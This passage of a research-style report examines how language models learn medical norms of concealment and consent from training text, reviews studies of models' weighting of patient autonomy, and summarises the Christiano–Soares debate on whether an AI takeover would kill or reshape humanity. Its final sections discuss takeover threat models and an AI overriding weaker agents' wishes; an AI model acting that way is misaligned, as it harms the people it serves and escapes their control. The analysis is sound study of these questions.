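*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of forty-four studies, found that patients preferred a more passive role when asked in general terms than when asked about specific treatments. A doctor who asks only one general question on admission would therefore probably overestimate how much patients want to delegate once they face a real decision. On average, only 60% of patients had the role they preferred, and the rest generally wanted more involvement.

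Language is another obstacle. In *Refugee Family Health Brokers' (FHBs') Experiences with Health Care Providers*, a study of relatives who help refugees deal with American doctors, one relative thought doctors should speak to the family first about cancer, so that the family could decide whether to tell the patient. If that relative is the interpreter, the doctor's question may never reach the patient, and the doctor will have no way of knowing. The doctor needs an interpreter from outside the family and some time with the patient without relatives present.

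## Which period's and which culture's norms language models learn from text

A language model may learn from both the paternalist medical codes of the past and the consent-based ones that replaced them. Its behavior depends partly on how often each norm appears in its training text, but also on where it appears.

### A rare norm can dominate in one context

In pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. If a passage begins like a medical textbook from 1890, the best prediction is what such a textbook would advise, even if nearly all the other training text disagrees. A model that averaged all the medical advice in its training text would therefore predict poorly.

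Suppose a collection contains a million passages in which a doctor decides whether to tell a patient about a fatal illness. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group of passages (invented) | Passages | Doctor hides the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| English, recent | 900,000 | 4% |
| English, before 1960 | 20,000 | 90% |
| Chinese, recent | 80,000 | 70% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 11% |

The doctor hides the diagnosis in only 11% of these passages overall, but a model that predicted them perfectly would have the doctor hide it 90% of the time when continuing an old English text and 70% of the time when continuing a Chinese one.

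Often a prompt does not reveal which group it belongs to. The model's prediction is then a weighted average:

P(hide | prompt) = sum over groups of P(group | prompt) × P(hide | group)

For an English prompt with no other clues, this gives a probability of concealment of about 6%. If the prompt has old-fashioned wording that occurs in half of the old English passages but only one in a hundred of the recent ones, then 10,000 old passages and 9,000 recent ones contain that wording. The probability of concealment rises to about 49%, even though the old passages make up only 2% of the collection.

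Real models predict less accurately than this, and they apply some of what they learn in one context to others. The example also counts what doctors do in the passages, whether or not the writer approves. A modern ethics textbook that condemns the doctors of 1961 teaches a model both that they hid diagnoses and that people now think this was wrong.

Post-training teaches a chatbot to answer largely in a modern context, so it rarely has to continue text like an 1890 textbook. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen models, some with post-training and some without. It found that the models already distinguished broad moral concerns, such as care and authority, after pretraining, and that post-training changed this structure selectively. The study did not cover medical norms, but if they work the same way, a model trained to respect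 patients' choices probably still has what it learned about concealing diagnoses.

### The languages and dates of training text

Most developers start from the archive of web pages collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, and filter it heavily. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that typical training sets contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), 42% of its pages are in English, but only 18.5% of the world's population speaks English. Chinese (5.6% of pages, 14.3% of speakers) and Arabic (0.7% of pages, 4.1% of speakers) are underrepresented. Japanese is overrepresented, with 5.6% of pages and 1.5% of speakers.

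Developers seldom publish the mix of languages they train on, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 sequences without a prompt and identifying the language of each. The table gives their estimates for three families of open-weight models, along with figures for their own sample of Common Crawl.

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Italian |
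|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 75% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose developers did publish the mixture. The estimates ranked the languages in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, which supports the order more than the exact percentages. The models are older than today's leading ones, whose mixtures may differ, but English seems to dominate even in a Chinese company's model.

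Even a small share of a huge collection is a lot of text. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in languages other than English, contains about 544 billion words of Mandarin and 331 billion of Japanese. A model trained on much of this text has many opportunities to learn how Chinese and Japanese doctors talk to families.

The date of a text is harder to establish than its language. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examines three large web collections, the oldest parts of which were copied from the web in 2013. The date of copying doesn't show when the text was written, since a page copied in 2020 may reproduce Percival's advice of 1803. Dates of writing are better known for C4, an English web collection. Most of its documents appeared after 2011, and it leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered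 Large Language Models* (2026).

Some developers add old books to their training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an open collection that includes American books from before 1929 and more than 130,000 books from the Library of Congress. But *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes a strong desire for recent books, because historical ones can reflect cultures very different from today's. Developers who choose recent books are favouring modern norms, including informed consent, before post-training begins.

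American works from before 1931 are free to use, and the web supplies plenty of text from recent decades, but most books from the years between are still under copyright. The American change in cancer disclosure happened during those years. Court judgments from the period are public, and developers who train on copyrighted books can include more text from it. Even so, models probably learn about the doctors of 1961 mainly from later writers, many of whom think those doctors were wrong.

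The balance of norms in training text therefore depends partly on when the web developed. If it had developed in the 1950s, its English pages would have contained far more advice to conceal cancer diagnoses from patients, and developers who wanted recent text would have selected that advice.

### How to count the two norms

None of these descriptions of training collections counts how much medical text recommends concealment and how much recommends consent, but the data for such a count exist. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an open collection of about two trillion tokens in which each document has a language label and, where known, a creation date. *TiC-LM* (2025) divides 2.9 trillion tokens of English web text by month from 2013 to 2024, so a count for each month would show whether the balance is still shifting.

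Researchers could search broadly in each language for passages about giving a patient serious news, then draw a random sample from each language, decade and genre. Searching for phrases such as "informed consent" would not be enough, because the term is too recent to appear in older text and is now printed on many routine forms. Native speakers would record who hears the news, who decides, and whether the writer recommends, condemns or merely describes the practice. If 5% of passages in a group recommended concealment, a random sample of 2,000 would usually estimate that share to within one percentage point. Researchers could then train a classifier on these labels to cover the rest of the collection, and check it against passages that people had labelled separately.

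Researchers counting paternalist passages would also have to count each one as many times as it is used in training, since developers remove some duplicates and repeat other documents. Even a perfect count would describe only the training text. Measuring the passages' effect would require training otherwise identical models with and without them.

### Models trained on old text

Several groups have taken a cruder approach and trained models only on text from before a certain year. One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and case law. Its medical text should be mostly paternalist, but the case law may include *Schloendorff* and the other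 early judgments on consent.

Modern influence is difficult to keep out of a historical model. Despite its cutoff, talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, because modern material slipped through the filters. Post-training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train talkie to answer questions. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score its answers, and trained it towards the ones that scored well. They admit that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. The version without post-training is therefore better for studying how talkie's answers treat other people's wishes.

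*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was built with more care over this. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost all from library books. The example answers used in post-training could contain only words from a historical source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But a modern model still helped to choose the examples and write some of the questions. TypewriterLM is also less capable. It answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while talkie answered 56% and a small modern model 77%, so an odd moral judgment from such a model may be a mistake rather than an opinion from 1913.

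Smaller models cover other places and periods. *TimeCapsule* (2026) uses mainly British text from 1800 to 1875, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses Polish text from before 1918. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to build a model of Chinese from before 1840. Many of the books had no dates, so in his first attempt he dated them by the first dynasty name in each book's opening lines. As a result, he misread the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The second version is much cleaner, but one medical classic in it still contains 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. Someone studying what Chinese doctors once told patients could easily mistake such notes for the original text.

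The best evidence that the period of the training text matters comes from comparing talkie with its "modern twin", a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues trained on web text. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both on questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When filling a gap in one of these texts, talkie gave the highest probability to an authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin. Since the two share a design and were trained with the same amount of computation, most of this difference must come from the text. Modern commercial models did better than talkie at writing their own answers, but no model was fully convincing.

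Underwood and colleagues also point out that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now, so their questions specify who is writing as well as when. The same applies to medicine, where Percival and Gisborne disagreed about lying to the sick. A model that gave a single "1803 answer" would misrepresent one of them.

### Talkie and GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether using talkie would change people's belief that morality has declined over the past century. It did, because participants came to think less highly of people a hundred years ago. To prepare the experiment, the researchers collected moral verdicts on twelve practices from talkie and from GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, and their verdicts were opposite on ten.

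The practices were married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office, police permits for buying guns, and employing an openly gay teacher. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and had it complete the sentence with a one-word judgment and then give a reason. They sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the most common side. Talkie's answer was "justifiable" for spanking and "unsuccessful" for interracial marriage.

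The two models disagreed on ten of the twelve practices, but this overstates how much they differ about morality in general. The researchers chose practices that people have argued about, and took four of them from a list of survey questions on which American opinion had changed a lot. A list that included murder and theft would have produced much more agreement.

In 94 of 300 initial draws, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of giving a verdict. The researchers then restricted GPT-5.5, but not talkie, to a positive or negative judgment. In some of the ten disagreements between the two models, GPT-5.5 might therefore have answered "it depends" without the restriction. This matters for a comparison with medicine, where "it depends on what the patient wants" may be the most deferential answer.

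We also can't assume that talkie's verdicts matched public opinion. Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, the earliest from the 1930s, and talkie's answer matched the majority's on only five. The polls were taken after its training text was written, so opinion may have changed in between. Published writing also overrepresents educated people. Finally, talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size and training as well as in the date of their text.

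None of the twelve questions was about telling patients the truth. Euthanasia and abortion are medical, but views on whether they are acceptable are weak evidence of views on whether a doctor may hide a diagnosis. Researchers could easily test for the latter with talkie and its modern twin, both without post-training. They could have each model complete "For a doctor to tell a patient that her illness is incurable is", allow neutral answers, and then try versions in which the patient has asked or her family objects. If talkie disapproved where its twin approved, the date of the text would be the most likely reason. If both approved, concealment may have been less dominant in writing before 1931 than the medical codes suggest.

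### The same dilemma in different languages

Changing the language of a prompt changes models' moral judgments, as it should if they learn norms by context, but the new judgments often fail to match those of people who speak the language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen models with public weights on general moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas came with judgments made by speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with those speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

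Another set came from China and included Chinese people's judgments. The models matched these judgments slightly better when prompted in Russian than in Chinese, and about as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese. They should have matched them best in Chinese if prompting in Chinese brought out Chinese norms.

Weak language skills probably explain part of the gap between English and the other languages. Takase and Honda gave models the same school mathematics problems in several languages. One version of Llama 3.1 solved 79% in English, 60% in Chinese and 53% in Japanese. The answers do not depend on culture, so a model that does worse on moral dilemmas in Hindi may just be worse at Hindi. But weak language skills cannot easily explain why Chinese had no advantage over English on the Chinese dilemmas, unless the models' better English happened to offset whatever Chinese norms they had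 learned.

Farid and colleagues also studied the reasons that one model, Qwen 3.5, gave for its judgments. In another model's classification of these reasons, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were. People's moral values, measured by a questionnaire in each language, had few and inconsistent links to the models' choices. The researchers conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts more than the principles behind them.

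Other recent studies have similar findings. Farid and colleagues cite Aksoy (2025), who found that models' moral profiles varied across eight languages, and Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), who found that models still matched Western answers to global values surveys better than non-Western ones. Nair and colleagues (2026) found that language changed how models classified situations in which one person might help another. This classification is close to the choice between deference and beneficence, but the study does not show which of the two a model would favour in Chinese or Arabic.

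To see where such judgments come from, Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, for phrases that matched its answers. About 89% of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, but a Chinese phrase will seldom match a page in any other language, so this is weak evidence of where the judgments came from. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers was copied word for word, so the model was mostly not repeating judgments it had read. It could have applied a principle learned from English pages to a question in Chinese, which this search would not have detected.

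These results suggest that the invented example is too simple. A model may well have learned that Chinese doctors often tell the family first, and continue a Chinese hospital story that way, but not recommend the practice when a Chinese user asks for advice. It is also unclear whose norms the model ought to match. Chinese patients and their relatives often disagree about disclosure, as American patients and doctors did in the 1950s, when the doctors wrote the medical textbooks. A model that reproduced a society's medical writing perfectly could therefore still be wrong about what patients in that society want.

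## How current language models weigh a patient's wishes

Besides studying training text, researchers can ask trained models what to do when a patient's wishes conflict with other values. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their results disagree.

### Fifty dilemmas with two answers each

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, a set of fifty medical dilemmas. Each describes a patient and offers two recommendations that a reasonable doctor might make. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the cases from patients described in the medical literature, and two doctors had to approve each one. They rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

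In one case, a girl born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She may survive, but perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want doctors to continue all treatment, but several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are out of proportion. Hospital policy and state law allow the doctor either to continue intensive care or to take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable.

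Each option in a case has a label for each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between patients). The label shows whether the option promotes the principle, violates it or does neither. In a psychiatric emergency, for example, holding a patient against his will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

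In January 2026 the researchers gave every case to twelve models, ten times each. They told each model to answer as an experienced doctor advising a patient and to pick one option. Twenty-five American doctors answered each case once. Neither the models nor the doctors saw the labels.

To infer priorities from the choices, the researchers score an option +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. For each principle they subtract the second option's score from the first's. They then find the four weights that best predict the choices, using this formula:

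log-odds of choosing the first option = sum over the four principles of (weight × difference in score)

A person is more likely to choose an option that better serves the principles they weigh heavily. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing the first option divided by the chance of choosing the second, so a total of zero means the two options are equally likely. A final step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

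A model's share for autonomy is different from how often it follows the patient's wishes. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the opposite, and nothing else is at stake. Working back from the published shares, the formula predicts that the doctors would choose autonomy about 56% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 22%. This is a large difference, but proportionally much smaller than the difference between their shares, 43.7% and 6.1%.

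### Models and doctors compared

The table gives the shares for the doctors' pooled answers and for eight of the twelve models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
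| Qwen 3 Max (Alibaba) | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Sonar Pro (Perplexity) | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the twelve models fall within the doctors' range, because eight were no further from the pooled doctors than 95% of individual doctors were. The other four, Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight.

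This conclusion makes the models look more like doctors than they are, because the measure of distance ignores direction. One doctor was far from the pooled profile because he gave autonomy 81% of the weight, but all twelve models gave it less weight than the pooled doctors did. Six models gave it less than 16.7%, the lowest weight any individual doctor gave it.

The conclusion also depends on the statistical method and the model version. A second analysis, which estimated all the doctors and models together, put the doctors' share for autonomy at 55.8% and found that four more models were probably outside the doctors' range. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its share for autonomy was 12.0%, just inside the doctors' range and about twice that of GPT-5.2. Its share for beneficence was almost the same as GPT-5.2's.

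A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, while in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. The comparison is not quite fair, since each doctor answered only once and might also have been consistent if asked ten times. But a popular model advises more people than any single doctor does, and Chandak and colleagues worry that a single model would impose one set of priorities on a great many patients. In ordinary care a patient can choose another doctor or get a second opinion, but the researchers see no comparable safeguard for models that patients consult directly.

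In a check that bears more directly on deference, the researchers rewrote the sentences about values in each case and gave the new versions to three models. Rewording alone changed fewer than 9% of the answers. Reversing the values, for instance by making a patient who preferred one treatment prefer the other, changed 23%. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not just to phrasing. But a doctor who always deferred would change his recommendation every time the patient changed her mind. Some of the reversed sentences weren't about the patient's wishes, so the 23% is only a rough guide to how often the models deferred.

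ValuePrism's cases are in English, and its doctors were unpaid American volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, where support for autonomy may be unusually strong. The labels are also disputable, since eight doctors who relabelled the cases agreed with one another on only 59% of the labels. With the new labels, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same full ranking of principles. The ranking of models by how closely their priorities matched the doctors' was more stable. The evidence that GPT-5.2 has different priorities from these doctors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it puts beneficence first.

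The choice of cases also matters, because doctors often rejected a draft on the grounds that the patient's capacity to decide, or a relative's authority to decide for her, already settled the question. ValuePrism therefore probably omits the case of a competent adult who refuses a blood transfusion, and a model with a low share for autonomy might still respect her refusal. "Autonomy" in these cases also includes more than deference to patients. The newborn's parents are requesting treatment on someone else's behalf, while informed consent gives patients only a right to refuse it.

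### Ethics exams give a different picture

An earlier test, *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite of ValuePrism. It has 3,648 questions on the same four principles, of which 2,182 are multiple-choice questions based on medical ethics textbooks and 1,466 are open questions about cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. A language model graded answers to the open questions against a list of points that medical experts had checked. Most models did best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 24 models.

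| | Autonomy, multiple choice | Beneficence, multiple choice | Autonomy, open | Beneficence, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.6 | 66.6 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 51.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.9 | 44.7 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 74.6 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
| MedGemma 27B (Google) | 76.5 | 41.5 | 64.2 | 64.7 |

Hong and colleagues write that the models struggled with beneficence especially on the open questions, but their figures show this weakness only on the multiple-choice ones. They also suggest that models often put autonomy or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. The scores alone cannot establish this. A model may also get a question about beneficence wrong because it has not learned the textbook's answer or because the question is a poor one.

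Exams test whether a model can identify what respect for autonomy requires, or mentions it when discussing a case, while ValuePrism's forced choices test whether the model favors autonomy or another principle when it cannot satisfy both. A model could explain the doctrine of consent perfectly and still recommend the treatment that the patient does not want, and the models' written answers in ValuePrism suggest that this happens. On average, the models mentioned about 86% of the principles at stake, including those on the losing side, and then nearly always recommended the same option.

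Medical staff in Nanjing showed a similar gap. They mostly supported telling patients directly but mostly left the decision to the family. A good score on an ethics exam could also overstate how far a model defers to patients. However, the two tests used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### When the patient says what she wants

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much a patient's own words change a model's advice. The study used one cancer case and one heart case, both based on records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Basu added one of twelve statements to each case, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Four models then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was on a scale from 1 to 5.

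Whenever the patient had stated a preference, the models reported that they had acknowledged it. But their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, or 13% to 27% of the 4-point maximum. Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, which does not match the study's index. For the eight statements that implied more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the implied direction, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

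Basu concludes that a model's assurance that it has considered the patient's values may hide how little its advice has changed. The worry is reasonable, because when Basu made GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before answering, its ratings moved slightly less than they did without this step.

But a small change in the ratings does not always mean that a model failed to defer. Nobody established how far the ratings should have moved, and a patient who dislikes side effects may still want the standard treatment for chest pain. Claude and Gemini rated their advice 2 on average when the patient stated no preference, so they had little room to become gentler. The statements about autonomy moved the ratings least, by about a third of a point, but a woman who wants to make her own decisions has not asked for more or less aggressive treatment. A doctor should respond by giving her more options, which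 the rating does not measure. The study used only two cases, ran each once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice, so it is best read as a pilot.

### Who makes the decision

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), Zhao, Han and colleagues gave eleven models 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case set two of the four principles against each other, and the models had to answer with a single letter. The models chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. They mostly favoured equal shares of resources over giving more to those in greater need.

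When autonomy and beneficence conflicted directly, the models usually chose autonomy. But in ValuePrism, eleven of the twelve models gave beneficence more weight. Some researchers worked on both studies, which used the same four principles, so a change of cases or models can evidently reverse the ranking. This is a good reason not to treat any of these rankings as a fixed trait of language models.

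Zhao and colleagues also found that the models' choices varied with who was making the decision in the story. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual decided, and 3.7 times higher when a medical team did, than when a committee did. For example, if a model chose autonomy in 30% of the committee cases, odds 5.7 times higher would mean choosing it in about 71% of the cases where an individual decided.

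The researchers call this an "authority bias" and say the models favour autonomy when the patient decides, but their data do not support this description. They identified individual decision makers by looking for clinical roles such as physician or surgeon, so the individual was apparently a clinician, not the patient. They also did not compare versions of the same case that differed only in the decision maker. Cases often involve a committee because people must share something scarce, so the committee cases probably differed from the others in many ways.

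A better test would repeat the same case with different decision makers. In one of the cases, a 35-year-old woman with a disease that is slowly taking away her ability to walk asks for an experimental gene therapy that could help her or make her much worse. Researchers could have her neurologist decide, then a committee, then her family. If the model's advice changed while her wishes stayed the same, it would be deferring to whoever held authority. In a hospital where relatives usually decide, such a model would tend to reinforce their power.

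### Developers' rules and the limits of pretraining as an explanation

Developers also tell their models how to treat people's wishes. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a programming error fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should still try to fix it the user's way, which is deference in the sense used here. But Claude should also give weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" "without being paternalistic or dishonest". A competent patient's refusal of treatment is clearly a decision within her own life, but it is less clear that a newborn's treatment falls within the parents' purview in the same way.

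OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for that company's models. Its October 2025 version aimed to "empower developers and users" while preventing serious harm. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency is close to deference and care is close to beneficence, but the announcement does not rank them.

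These documents describe what developers want, and Askell and colleagues admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic also gives Claude supplementary guidance on medical advice.

Pretraining text alone therefore cannot explain how a finished model treats patients. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Comparing the two Google models in the table of exam scores gives more direct evidence. MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with further medical training, so both started from the same pretraining. The further training raised the score for beneficence on multiple-choice questions from 15.4 to 41.5, and the score for autonomy on open questions from 39.3 to 64.2.

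Instructions can also affect how much weight a model gives a patient's wishes. ValuePrism told all the models to answer as an experienced doctor, which may have led them to give the kind of advice doctors give in the models' training text. The same models might defer more to a user who asks for help in her own name.

Models from Chinese companies gave autonomy about as much weight as models from American and French ones. In ValuePrism, its average share was 16.6% for the five Chinese companies' models and 16.2% for the seven others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the culture of a developer's home country determines the weight, because the cases were in English and even a Chinese company's model may learn mostly from English text. But shares within the American and French group ranged from 6.1% to 31.2%, although these companies probably train on much of the same web text.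 Differences in later training are a likely reason, but the companies' pretraining mixtures also differ, and nobody has separated the two effects. Similarly, Basu does not know whether training data or human feedback made GPT-5.2's advice more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case.

Post-training also reflects the history of medicine. The people who wrote that Claude should care for users "without being paternalistic" live in a society whose doctors had largely stopped defending paternalism decades earlier. A developer's rules can therefore pass on the recent norm of deferring to patients even if the pretraining text does not.

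Researchers could separate these influences by giving the same fifty cases to a model before and after post-training. The earlier version only continues text, so they would have to present each case as a story and measure which recommendation by the doctor the model assigns a higher probability. If the share of recommendations favoring autonomy rose or fell sharply between the two versions, post-training would have caused the change.

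## From medical norms to the dispositions of AI systems

A patient who dislikes a chatbot's medical advice can ignore it. Researchers who study the risks of far more capable AI ask how it would treat people who could not stop it. They disagree partly about whether respect for the wishes of weaker agents is a peculiarity of human history, and the history of medicine is relevant to that question.

### Christiano and Soares on weak agents

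Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2023 essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" that broad concern for other beings is a human value, which an AI will not acquire just by becoming intelligent. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed, but he objected to a stronger suggestion he found in the essay, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

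Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought it unlikely that AI would be completely indifferent to humans. He argued that people care a little about agents too weak to help or harm them. They care whether actual cows get what cows want, and they kill cows because they gain something by it. He measured kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want, and thought humanity's share was above a millionth. As he read them, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He found this confidence odd, given that the only intelligent species anyone has observed is at least a million times kinder.

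Soares agreed that a trillionth might be enough to give people an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in exactly the right way. He doubted that it would, and also that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expected that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes. Anyone who wants to do right by a weaker creature also has views about how it should develop, and must decide which of its preferences count: the ones it states, the ones its behaviour reveals, or the ones it would have after long reflection. Soares thought that humans had settled on one contingent combination of answers and that an AI would probably settle on another, with results about as bad for us as death.

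Christiano replied that most people trying to help someone will try something else if that person hates the help. They would ask the aliens, learn that the aliens did not want to be murdered, and spare them. Soares had a subtler failure in mind, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences agree to each step of a process and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. His view shifted slightly during the exchange, and he came to give at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

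### Ten accidents or ten sources

According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to about ten features of our past. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, and used empathy to predict one another. Yudkowsky concluded that kindness depends on so many accidents that machine learning would almost certainly not reproduce it.

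Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten different things each make humans somewhat kinder, then other minds will probably have their own assortment of causes of kindness, and humans are less likely to be unusual than if their kindness had a single cause. Simple arithmetic, which is not Christiano's, shows why. Suppose kindness is the sum of n independent contributions, each with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation of kindness across species, divided by its mean, is then s/(m√n). If s equals m, this ratio is 100% with one contribution and 32% with ten, so very unkind species become rare.

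If kindness instead requires all ten features together, and each has an even chance of occurring, all ten would coincide in about one in a thousand cases. Christiano's argument therefore depends on each cause contributing separately, and he pointed out that nobody had given a reason to think the causes work only in combination. It also depends on AI systems having their own sources of kindness. He suggested that they do, because they learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and because seeming kind helps them in training. He accepted one argument against his view. Evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness is a serious handicap in enough of that training, it will eventually disappear.

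### Kind doctors who did not ask

Neither Christiano nor Soares mentions medicine in this exchange, so the comparison with doctors is this report's own reasoning.

The medical history poses a problem for Christiano's claim that ordinary helpers consult the people they help. Doctors and patients belong to the same species and usually share a language, yet the Chicago doctors of 1961 mostly preferred to withhold a diagnosis that most patients wanted to hear. They were acting for the weaker party's good as they saw it, which is roughly how Soares expects humans to treat aliens. Families in Japan and China also withheld diagnoses from people they loved, though they often wanted the truth for themselves. Medicine took a long time to start asking patients what they wanted, which suggests that asking does not come naturally to everyone who cares about the person they are helping.

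Medical history is easier to reconcile with Christiano's main conclusion, that an agent with a little kindness would probably not kill everyone. A doctor who called a cancer an inflammation usually still treated it as well as he could. Concealment could do great harm, as it did to the Chinese woman with leukaemia, but her husband and doctors cared whether she lived. An AI that had absorbed only the old medical ethics might lie to people for their own good, but it would have a reason to keep them alive.

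Soares could answer that this kind of care was tolerable only because doctors could do so little. Percival's doctor could control what a patient knew, but he could not change her so that the truth no longer upset her. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that wants to preserve people with humans who want to preserve nature. Such humans might still remove the parasites if they could, and the AI might likewise alter the people. It seems true of paternalism in general that the more a helper can change, the more it matters whether he consults anyone.

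The supplement also lists ways an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still serve them badly. For example, it could govern humanity by the values of the 2020s, however much people came to resent those values over the following millennia. Similarly, a system that had permanently adopted American medical opinion in 1961 would still be hiding cancer diagnoses from patients who wanted to know.

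### The inference from medical text

The history of medicine could also matter more directly, because language models learn from text that contains it. The argument has three steps:

1. An AI system's dispositions partly reflect the human text it learned from.
2. That text records deference to patients as a recent and local norm.
3. The deference that an AI system inherits may therefore be weak or unstable.

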